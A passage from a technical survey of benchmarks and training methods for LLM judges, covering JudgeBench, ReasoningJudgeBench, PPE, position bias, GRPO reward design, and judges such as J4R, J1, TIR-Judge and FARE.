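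The researchers also asked four models to solve the questions themselves. Overall, judging was hardly easier than solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6%. GPT-4o's solving rate partly reflects the filter, which keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The gap between solving and judging was larger in some subjects. Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of those pairs correctly. The researchers infer that errors in mathematics are easier to identify than errors in code.

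### ReasoningJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues considered *JudgeBench* too small and too narrow, and built ReasoningJudgeBench with 1,483 pairs. It covers types of reasoning that *JudgeBench* lacks:

| Split | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 598 | Reading comprehension from professional entrance tests, Boolean expressions, formal logic, science questions |
| Everyday | 325 | Cause and effect, ambiguous references, word order, questions that need several unstated facts |
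| Domain | 300 | Specialist questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines |
| Math | 260 | Olympiad problems, AIME 2024 and 2025, multi-step arithmetic |

With this many pairs, the margin of error falls to about 2.5 points. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, but it produced only 15 usable pairs from the AIME problems, so Xu and colleagues added answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The mathematics split is therefore harder for these two models than for others.

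The test's reading comprehension questions, 289 pairs or about a fifth of the total, come from the validation set of a collection called ReClor. Xu and colleagues trained their judge partly on ReClor's training set, which contains different questions with similar style and subject matter.

### PPE Correctness

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues published in 2024, is a test for reward models. Its correctness part contains many answers to questions with known solutions. Xu and colleagues used about 2,500 pairs of answers from each of three subjects: basic Python programming (MBPP), competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Several weaker models wrote these answers, while the other two tests use answers from a stronger model.

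PPE scores from different papers are often not comparable. In the original test, the judge sees each pair in one fixed order, while Xu and colleagues show it in both orders and require a correct verdict each time. Subramanian uses a best-of-16 version, in which the judge scores 16 answers to the same question and earns credit only if its top-ranked answer is correct. This resembles a common use of judges, choosing one answer from many attempts. It is also stricter, because scoring a single wrong answer too highly can lose the judge credit for the whole question.

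In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was right in both orders on 95% of the mathematics pairs and 71% of the science pairs, but on only 53% of the programming pairs. The programming score looks oddly low because o1 scored 93% on the contest problems in *JudgeBench*, which should be harder to judge than basic Python. A general inability to judge code therefore cannot explain it. The labels may be wrong, since a sensible program can fail if the tests check details that the short problem descriptions leave open.

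### What a correct final answer leaves out

In all three tests the label depends on the result, and bad reasoning can lead to a correct result. In the AIME example, answer B would count as correct because it reaches 70, even though it gives no argument that its list of bases is complete. A response is more likely to be correct by luck when a question has few possible answers, such as whether a Boolean expression is true. A judge loses credit if it rejects a response with a correct result because the reasoning is flawed.

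Conversely, a judge can pick the right response without reading any of the reasoning, by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), discussing models that grade individual steps, states that telling right final answers from wrong ones and detecting errors in the process are different abilities that need separate measures.

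Subramanian's experiments show that a judge can score highly on *JudgeBench* by comparing final answers with a reference. The study tested 14 decision models, which answer a question about a text with only a probability. When asked which of two responses was better, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. GPT-5.6 then wrote one short reference answer for each question, and the decision models only had to judge whether a response's final answer agreed with it. With this method, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best reasoning judges in the study, although they did not have to check any reasoning.

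A high score on *JudgeBench* is therefore good evidence that a judge, or whoever supplied its reference, can find the right answer, but much weaker evidence that the judge can follow an argument and locate the mistake.

### How untrained models score

Xu and colleagues also ran general models on ReasoningJudgeBench with nothing more than a prompt. The second column below gives their published scores from 2025. The other columns follow from the consistency figures in the same table, on the assumption that every output contained a readable choice between A and B. (The paper's main table swaps the multi-hop scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the figures here come from its appendix.)

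| Model | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Per-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.1% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 79.3% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 13.5% | 17.1% | 78.0% |
| o3-mini | 65.1% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 14.4% | 27.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3% | 25.2% | 25.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 28.3% | 26.5% | 58.5% |
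| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.9% | 35.3% | 27.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2% | 27.6% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 24.6% | 51.1% | 49.8% |

The o-series models and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They did best on mathematics, where o1 scored 90.4% and DeepSeek-R1 86.2%. On everyday reasoning, o1 scored 58.2% and DeepSeek-R1 40.0%. A judge can work out an exact result in mathematics, which may explain part of the difference.

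The results for Llama 3.1 8B are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Llama 3.3 70B was much more consistent, picking the same response in both orders on 72% of pairs, nearly as often as GPT-4o. But it was wrong in both orders almost as often as it was right in both, so its verdicts gave almost no indication of which answer was correct.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher on *JudgeBench* when it used more computation, rising from 70.6% at its low reasoning setting to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Most of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where its score rose from 69% to 90%. It gained less than five points on the knowledge questions, presumably because reasoning for longer doesn't help when the model lacks the necessary facts.

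Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026 Subramanian reported that, with reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on *JudgeBench* and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. These figures average the two orders, so they are not directly comparable with the older scores, which require a correct verdict in both. If they average the accuracy in each order, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict with the order on at most 10.6% of pairs and was right in both orders on at least 89.4%, well above o3-mini's best result.

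Reasoning made an even larger difference on the best-of-16 version of PPE. GPT-5.6's top-ranked answer was correct on 74.4% of questions without reasoning and on 91.2% with it. Opus 5.5 with reasoning reached 94.6%. The strongest general models therefore have little room left to improve on *JudgeBench* and PPE, though both benchmarks can still distinguish between smaller judges.

### Harder tasks and more flips

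To argue for a new training method, Xu and colleagues first compare 11 judges on four test sets. Three of the sets involve little reasoning: one on helpfulness and safety, one on long answers to general questions, and one on summaries. The fourth is *JudgeBench*. The judges were less consistent where they were less accurate, and they were very inconsistent on *JudgeBench*. Some had already been trained by reinforcement learning, so Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning does not fix the inconsistency. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that position bias persists in most specialised judges on *JudgeBench*, PPE and two other tests.

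The pattern is believable, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Only one of the four sets tests reasoning, and it differs from the others in subject, length and difficulty. Accuracy and consistency may also tend to fall together because of how they are defined. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy means the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. If it means the same here, every verdict that flips with the order lowers both measures.

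Better evidence that close decisions produce flips comes from outside the study of judges. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked language models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They designed the pairs in advance and showed each pair in both orders, so most of the comparison does not depend on the models' verdicts. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons across seven open models. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position determined 14% of the choices. When the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the model's own estimated preferences, it determined 42%.

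A correct proof is much better than an incorrect one, but the two can look similar in quality to a judge that cannot find the error. A hard problem can therefore have the same effect as a near tie.

Xu and colleagues go further and describe inconsistent judges as guessing. We can test this roughly with the table above. On pairs that a judge decides by independent coin tosses, it should be wrong in both orders half as often as it flips. The results for Llama 3.1 8B (24.6% and 51.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (14.4% and 27.1%) fit this pattern. But GPT-4o flipped on 26.5% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on 28.3%, when guessing predicts about 13%. GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini also made about twice as many such errors as guessing predicts. If the judges favoured one slot when guessing, the predicted share of these errors would be even lower.

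So guessing explains only part of the failure. On many pairs, these judges preferred the wrong answer in both orders, because they found it more convincing or made the same mistake themselves. Training a judge to be consistent across orders would not correct these errors, because its verdicts on these pairs are already consistent.

### Does thinking first reduce position bias?

Reasoning before the verdict clearly improves accuracy on these tests. Its effect on position bias is less clear, and studies have reached opposite conclusions.

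*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison, testing small Qwen3 models on the same prompts with their built-in thinking switched on and off. In a test of bias on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, thinking raised the average consistency of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 83.4% to 91.3%. The whole gain came from the harder material. Consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on the reasoning pairs and stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat pairs.

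Accuracy on the reasoning pairs also rose, from 77.1% to 96.1%. Jayarao and colleagues showed each pair in both positions, so the gain is in per-order accuracy and not only in consistency. The thinking mode used about 2.5 times as much computation on these pairs. However, RewardBench's reasoning pairs are easy by current standards. *JudgeBench* notes that the best models already scored up to 97% on them, probably because their training included similar data.

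Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on different tasks in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct option through all four positions of multiple-choice questions, and the one useful document through a set of 20. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. On the multiple-choice questions, asking the models to think step by step reduced this gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 12.1 to 2.7 for one with 235 billion. They describe models with a full thinking mode as almost immune to position bias.

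That description slightly overstates the results. The researchers tested the thinking mode only on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias on the multiple-choice questions to begin with. Step-by-step prompting made no difference to GPT-5.2's gap when the prompt contained no examples. With five worked examples, the gap was 8.1 points with step-by-step prompting and 2.2 when the model answered directly. The measure can also miss flips, because errors that favour different positions on different questions cancel out.

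The document task suggests how thinking might help. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which a DeepSeek model did better with thinking than without. In about two thirds of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one. A pairwise judge also has to weigh conflicting texts, but it compares two long answers rather than searching 20 documents.

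*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) often contradicts these findings. It reports that reasoning models remain biased and favour the later answer. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the label 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first.

But the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 also favored the second response, and much more strongly. On the same pairs, it agreed with the label 93% of the time when the better response came second and only 39% when it came first. Averaged over the four preference sets, the gap between the two positions was about 35 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 points for DeepSeek-R1, so the reasoning model is still biased, but about a third as much as its closest counterpart. On factual questions with ten options, the order barely affected DeepSeek-R1. In chemistry, its accuracy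 was 92% with the correct option first and 91% with it last, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 57% to 37%.

Wang, Lou and colleagues suspect that the models prefer later answers because they were trained on texts in which long reasoning leads to a conclusion, and so treat whatever comes last as the considered result. To test this, they inserted a phrase like "let me think about it" between the two responses, and the DeepSeek models' preference for the later one grew. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3, so it is not limited to reasoning models.

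The clearest case of bias growing comes from Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices. They repeated the experiment with four small models, this time telling each to explain its reasoning before choosing. Their estimate of position bias is a change in log-odds, which the last two columns convert into the odds of picking the favoured slot when the two portfolios are equally attractive:

| Model | Direct choice | After written reasoning |
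|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 to 1 for the first | 13.8 to 1 for the first |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 to 1 for the first | 8.4 to 1 for the first |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.5 to 1 for the first | 4.6 to 1 for the first |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.4 to 1 for the first | 3.1 to 1 for the second |

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a preference for a slot instead of correcting it. A less troubling possibility is that the reasoning only makes the model more certain. A model is usually more certain of what it says next after writing out its reasons, and this enlarges every log-odds figure, including those that reflect the content. The estimates can therefore grow without position deciding more of the choices. But this does not explain why Qwen3 8B changed direction.

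Differences in model size do not explain why these studies disagree. A model with 4 billion parameters became much more consistent when it reasoned, while models twice as large became more biased. Even for the same model, Qwen3 8B, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the position gap on multiple-choice questions, from 6.6 to 5.0 points, but reversed the bias on portfolios.

The task is a better explanation. Multiple-choice questions and RewardBench's reasoning pairs have a right answer, and once the model has worked it out, the order matters little. No calculation can show which of two reasonable portfolios is better, so position can still affect the choice even after the model reasons. Preference pairs and the results for them fall in between. The type of reasoning also differs, since Buchanan and Foster only asked for an explanation, whereas Jayarao and colleagues used a mode that the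 model had learned in training.

The existence of a right answer helps a judge only if the judge can work it out. On ReasoningJudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1's per-order accuracy was ten points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, but it changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 27.1% of pairs, compared with 25.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Its advantage came almost entirely from pairs that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong in both orders. A reasoning model can thus judge hard problems considerably better and still be just as sensitive to answer order.

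## Preparing the training pairs and the reward

Before reinforcement learning can start, the developer needs pairs of answers with a known winner, a model to train as the judge, and a rule that turns each verdict into a reward. All three affect what the judge learns.

### Pairs with a known winner

Xu and colleagues trained J4R, the Salesforce judge, on only 10,000 pairs. They took questions from the training sets of ReClor and of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then sampled 20 answers from open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and paired correct answers with incorrect ones.

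These labels depend on the final answer, as they do in *JudgeBench*, so some answers labelled as better are right only by luck, despite a flawed argument. Such labels do more harm in training than in a test, because the reward reinforces rollouts that accept the flawed argument and suppresses those that reject it. If a pair mixes models, a judge can also earn reward by recognising the larger model's style, because larger models are right more often. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise their training set.

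To train J1 to judge both mathematics and ordinary chat, Whitehouse and colleagues combined 5,000 MATH pairs with 17,000 pairs built on WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to chatbots. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a language model wrote a distorted version of each prompt and answered that. For example, a request for a dinner menu for six vegetarians might become a request for a menu for six children. The answer to the distorted prompt counts as the worse one.

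This method needs no human raters, but the label shows only which answer fits the prompt. A judge can earn the reward by checking relevance, without checking facts or reasoning. If the distortion is slight, the answer labeled worse may be better.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge from Google and Emory University that can run code. Its training data mix human and synthetic preferences. The 26,000 examples cover mathematics, programming, general reasoning, helpfulness, safety and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. About half are pairwise, and nearly all the rest are pointwise.

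Labels based on human preferences reflect raters' tendency to favor long or plausible answers. In the main helpfulness collection, the researchers kept only pairs in which raters marked one answer as clearly better. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes the close decisions, where judges change their verdicts most often. For mathematics, they used an automatic checker, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

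Random label errors mostly slow training down, because they reward a behaviour in some pairs and penalise it in others, but systematic errors teach the judge a wrong rule. This risk is greatest when another model supplies the labels. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained on 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, which accepted many wrong answers when Zheng and colleagues tested it on mathematics. Xu and colleagues later ran the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM on *JudgeBench*, where it was right in both orders on 33.7% of pairs, compared with 38.9% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The labels may not be the only cause of the lower score, because JudgeLRM often broke the output format in this test.

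### The starting model

Xu and colleagues trained J4R starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and from CompassJudger-7B, a judge that had already gone through large-scale SFT. The table shows consistent accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with EIS-GRPO, their variant of GRPO.

| Starting model | JudgeBench before | JudgeBench after | ReasoningJudgeBench before | ReasoningJudgeBench after |
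|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 52.3% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 56.9% | 37.8% | 45.0% |

The general model gained more from training, closing over half of its gap with the existing judge on both tests, but it still scored lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour correct reasoning that it could already produce some of the time, so a model that already judges better starts with an advantage.

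After training on reasoning pairs, the existing judge's accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, while the general model's rose from 72.4% to 76.5%.

A third option is to teach a general model to reason about judgements before reinforcement learning starts. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 8,700 examples written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper reports that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability. The stronger models knew which answer was better and had to justify that choice, so their reasoning may support the verdict well without being a good way to reach it.

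RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes its own weighted criteria. For reasoning, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its solution.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried starting models that had already learned general reasoning from 800,000 outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These went straight to reinforcement learning:

| Size | RM-Bench, 8,700 judging examples | RM-Bench, 800,000 general examples | Average of three tests, 8,700 judging examples | Average of three tests, 800,000 general examples |
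|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.2% | 72.4% | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| 14B | 76.1% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| 32B | 79.1% | 83.9% | 81.2% | 81.5% |

General reasoning practice helped at every size on RM-Bench, the most reasoning-heavy of the three tests. Averaged over the three tests, the models warmed up on the much smaller set of judging examples did better at 7 billion parameters and almost as well at 32 billion. The models differ in more than their warm-up, since the 7-billion-parameter versions come from different branches of the Qwen family.

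### Correctness, format and penalties

J4R's reward is the sum of a verdict score and a format score. The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The format score is 0.5 if the output is well formatted and -0.5 if it is not. A correct verdict in a bad format therefore gets 0.5, the same as a wrong verdict in a good format.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and well formatted, two are correct but badly formatted, and two are wrong but well formatted. The rewards are 1.5 for the first four and 0.5 for the others, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Plain GRPO then gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, so it suppresses the correct but badly formatted verdicts as strongly as the wrong ones.

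A group with no correct verdict is worse. If all eight rollouts are wrong and one is also badly formatted, the seven well-formatted ones get an advantage of +0.378, and training makes these wrong judgements more likely. Both problems fade once the model has learned the format, because a bonus that every rollout receives cancels out within the group.

A format reward may be unnecessary for a model that already follows the format. Chen, Li and colleagues tried one for RM-R1, found no significant difference and dropped it. Their final reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

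Whitehouse and colleagues tested a format reward and a penalty for wrong verdicts on the 8-billion-parameter J1. They also tried rewarding agreement between the verdicts for the two answer orders. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a 205-pair test of whether answers meet detailed instructions, require a correct verdict in both orders, while the other tests use only one order.

| Reward | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
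|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct verdict, otherwise 0 | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 42.0% | 73.4% | 48.3% |
| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0% | 59.1% | 85.4% | 44.9% | 70.8% | 42.0% |
| With a format reward | 60.2% | 58.3% | 85.6% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 49.3% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the simplest reward works best and that the additions slightly harm performance, but the table supports only the weaker conclusion that neither addition gave a clear gain.

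In theory, the penalty should change almost nothing, because GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from rewards of 1 and 0. It could make a difference only if the trainer gives a third reward value to outputs without a readable verdict.

With the penalty, the score fell by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and rose by 2.9 on *JudgeBench*. These changes probably reflect chance differences between training runs. If so, differences of a few points between rewards or recipes mean little on small tests unless researchers repeat the training.

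### Rewarding the scores behind the verdict

JudgeLRM gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the higher score decides the verdict. This allows a more detailed reward, because the training data contain GPT-4's scores and not only its preference. Chen, Hu and colleagues add up four terms:

- Format: 1 for a correct format, −0.5 for scores outside the permitted range and −1 for severe errors.
- Relation: 2 if the judge ranks the answers as the label does, including ties, and −1.5 otherwise.
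- Absolute score: 1 if both scores match the label exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points.
- Confidence: 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as wide as the gap in the label.

If the label gives the answers 8 and 4, different outputs earn these rewards:

| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute score | Confidence | Total |
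|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The ranking affects the reward most, but two correct rankings can now earn different rewards, so a group in which every verdict is right can still produce an update. However, the confidence term rewards the judge for exaggerating differences. Scores of 9 and 4 earn more than 7 and 4, although both pairs contain a single error of one point.

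Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the score terms on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. Without the absolute and confidence terms, the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Most of this loss seems to come from ties, because F1 fell only from 83.5 to 82.4 on the roughly 90% of comparisons with a winner. The two terms may therefore do little for a judge that only has to choose between A and B.

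The researchers also tried a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement stayed the same and F1 fell to 71.3, so longer reasoning did not improve the judgements.

### A judge that runs code

TIR-Judge can write a short Python program in the middle of a judgement, read the result and continue reasoning, up to three times before giving its verdict. In an example from Xu, Chen and colleagues, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B, and found that B contained lower-case letters. TIR-Judge correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counted by reading and got 23 for A and 20 for B, but then stated that B had more and chose B.

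During training, the model learns from the reasoning and the code it writes but not from the program's output. Otherwise it might memorise results instead of computing them. The reward is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × C)

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. C is 1 if the format is right, the code runs without errors and the judge stays within three calls, and 0 otherwise. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, C also requires that the judge use no code at all. A correct and clean judgement earns 1, a correct but flawed one earns 0.1, and a wrong one always earns 0.

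Multiplying the terms avoids the worst problem with J4R's sum, because good formatting gets no reinforcement when every verdict in a group is wrong. It helps less with correct verdicts that have flaws. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the two correct but badly formatted ones would get an advantage of −0.89 and the two wrong ones −1.10, so GRPO would still suppress the correct verdicts almost as strongly as the wrong ones.

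Xu, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of TIR-Judge. For one, TIR-Judge-Distill, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote judgements with code, and the researchers kept about 10,000 that reached the right verdict. They trained the student model on these with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning.

TIR-Judge-Zero was trained without a teacher model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled four judgements per prompt and discarded any with a wrong verdict, a bad format or a code error. They kept one of the remaining judgements for each prompt, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They then fine-tuned the original model on these judgements, applied reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle. Training took 29 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $690, compared with 11 hours and $340 for the distilled version.

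The table shows pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness for the 8-billion-parameter judges:

| Subject | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code, no training | TIR-Judge-Distill | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 58.4% | 60.8% | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| University-level knowledge | 73.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
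| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 75.7% |

Access to code barely changed the untrained model's average, while training raised it by up to ten points. The gains were largest where a program can check the answer. In science, where a short program can rarely do this, the trained judges did only slightly better or slightly worse than the starting model.

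A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained the judge on the same data with code execution switched off, it did worse on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety.

The results for TIR-Judge-Zero, unlike those for RM-R1, suggest that a teacher is not always necessary. At 4 billion parameters, it averaged 76.3% on PPE, compared with 71.3% for the distilled version. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% on the science pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so many of its outputs probably contained no readable verdict. Learning to give one may account for part of its improvement.

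The judge is also useful for choosing among many answers. Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 in a single attempt, and 4 by majority vote over 16 attempts. When the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero chose among the 16 answers to each problem through a series of pairwise comparisons, it picked a correct answer for 13 problems. RRM-7B, a competing judge that reasons only in text, did so for 8.

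These results leave TIR-Judge's position bias unknown, because Xu, Chen and colleagues showed each pair in one random order. TIR-Judge-Zero's 72.0% on *JudgeBench* is therefore not comparable with J4R's 56.9%, which counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, for example, scored 78.4% in the TIR-Judge tests but 54.3% in the J4R tests. Position bias alone can hardly explain this gap. RM-R1's verdict would have to change with the order on about 48% of pairs, which, added to the 54.3% it judged correctly in both orders, leaves no room for pairs it got wrong in both. The setups must therefore have differed in other ways too.

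### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared training methods on J4R's 10,000 pairs, starting each time from CompassJudger-7B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the critiques for SFT and DPO, while the model being trained wrote its own for plain GRPO. The researchers balanced the data for plain GRPO so that A and B were each correct half the time. The per-order accuracy below follows from their consistency figures, assuming that every output contained a readable verdict.

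| Training | JudgeBench, both orders correct | JudgeBench, per-order accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders correct | ReasoningJudgeBench, per-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| SFT | 42.9% | 61.4% | 33.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 62.4% | 38.8% | 54.0% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 53.6% |

SFT and DPO both lowered consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench*. Xu, Zhou and colleagues blame the weak teacher and the difference between its texts and what the student would write. The evidence against DPO is thin, because its drop on *JudgeBench* was nine pairs out of 350 and it gained slightly on ReasoningJudgeBench.

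GRPO's advantage also looks different on the larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, where per-order accuracy was nearly the same for all four judges and slightly highest after SFT. SFT lowered consistent accuracy because the judge flipped more often. GRPO raised it by making the judge flip less often, without making the judge noticeably better at recognising the correct answer.

J1 provides stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can improve judgement itself. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same 22,000 pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, J1 had an accuracy of 57.3% on *JudgeBench*, averaged over both orders of the answers, compared with 50.5% for EvalPlanner. At 70 billion parameters, the difference on PPE Correctness was smaller, with J1 scoring 72.9% and EvalPlanner 70.2%.

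Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning matters most for judgements that require reasoning. They divided PandaLM into five categories and compared JudgeLRM with a model trained by SFT on the same data. JudgeLRM's F1 was 4.5 points higher in the category where the largest share of judgements required reasoning (29%), and the same in the category with the smallest share (7%).

There are only five categories, and the shares depend on a prompted model's ratings of how much reasoning each judgement needs. One printed rating shows how unreliable these can be. The two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 were x = 2 and x = 0. The model rated the judgement as needing little reasoning, on the grounds that x = 2 is plainly correct. But x = 2 gives −20 and the only real solution is x = 4, so both answers are wrong, and the human annotators had recorded a tie.

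The main challenge to reinforcement learning comes from the Salesforce group itself. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained two judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairwise. They used rejection-sampling SFT, which works like this:

1. Take a new batch of examples and sample four judgements of each from the current model.
2. Keep one correct judgement per example, chosen at random, and discard examples that have none.
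3. Train the model on the kept judgements by SFT, then continue with the next batch.

Like GRPO, this method learns from the model's own outputs and uses the label to select among them. But it only reinforces correct outputs and never directly suppresses incorrect ones. It also takes less compute and is more stable, which is why the researchers could use so much data. The smaller judge starts from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that has had a short warm-up, and the larger starts from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B.

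| Judge | JudgeBench, both orders correct | ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders correct | PPE Correctness, one order | Consistency, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B starting model | 48.3% | 40.6% | 60.5% | 72.6% |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 57.1% | 74.4% | 82.9% |

SFT can therefore produce a strong judge of reasoning, and the poor result in the J4R comparison is probably due more to the teacher's critiques than to SFT itself. FARE-8B and J4R perform about equally well on *JudgeBench*, although J4R used 250 times fewer examples for this stage of training. The difference is smaller in sampled judgements, since one pass through J4R's data at 32 rollouts per pair takes 320,000 and FARE's data at four per example take 10 million. J4R also benefited from CompassJudger's earlier training, which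 is not included in these counts.

FARE-8B scores six points higher than J4R on ReasoningJudgeBench. This may be because it trained on more data, or because its training data include questions from ReClor, StrategyQA and Folio, three of the collections used to build the test. The researchers removed overlapping questions, but practice with the same kinds of question could still help. J4R trained on only one of these three collections.

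TIR-Judge offers the most direct comparison of rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained one version only by SFT on its own correct judgements, which improved it modestly, while reinforcement learning brought large gains. This result may be specific to judges that run code, since the starting model wrote poor code and had few good examples to learn from.

Together, the results favour training on the model's own judgements over imitating a teacher's. Reinforcement learning seems to improve a judge more than rejection sampling does when there are few training pairs, but rejection sampling can match it with far more data. No study here compares the two methods for a text-only judge using the same starting model and examples.

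FARE also casts doubt on the value of the written critique. Between 40% and 60% of its training judgements contained only a verdict. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues told FARE-8B to skip the critique, its consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench* rose from 55.7% to 60.0%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of FARE-20B, whose starting model had learned to reason before answering, from 64.3% to 62.0%.

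Several of these judges became less sensitive to order without being rewarded for consistency. FARE-8B's average consistency rose by almost ten points during training, while its accuracy on PPE, measured with the answers in only one order, rose by only about three. JudgeLRM's consistency on chat comparisons rose from 77.1% to 84.5%, but it went from favouring the first answer by 3.0 points to favouring the second by 4.7.

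## Balancing the data and rewarding agreement between orders

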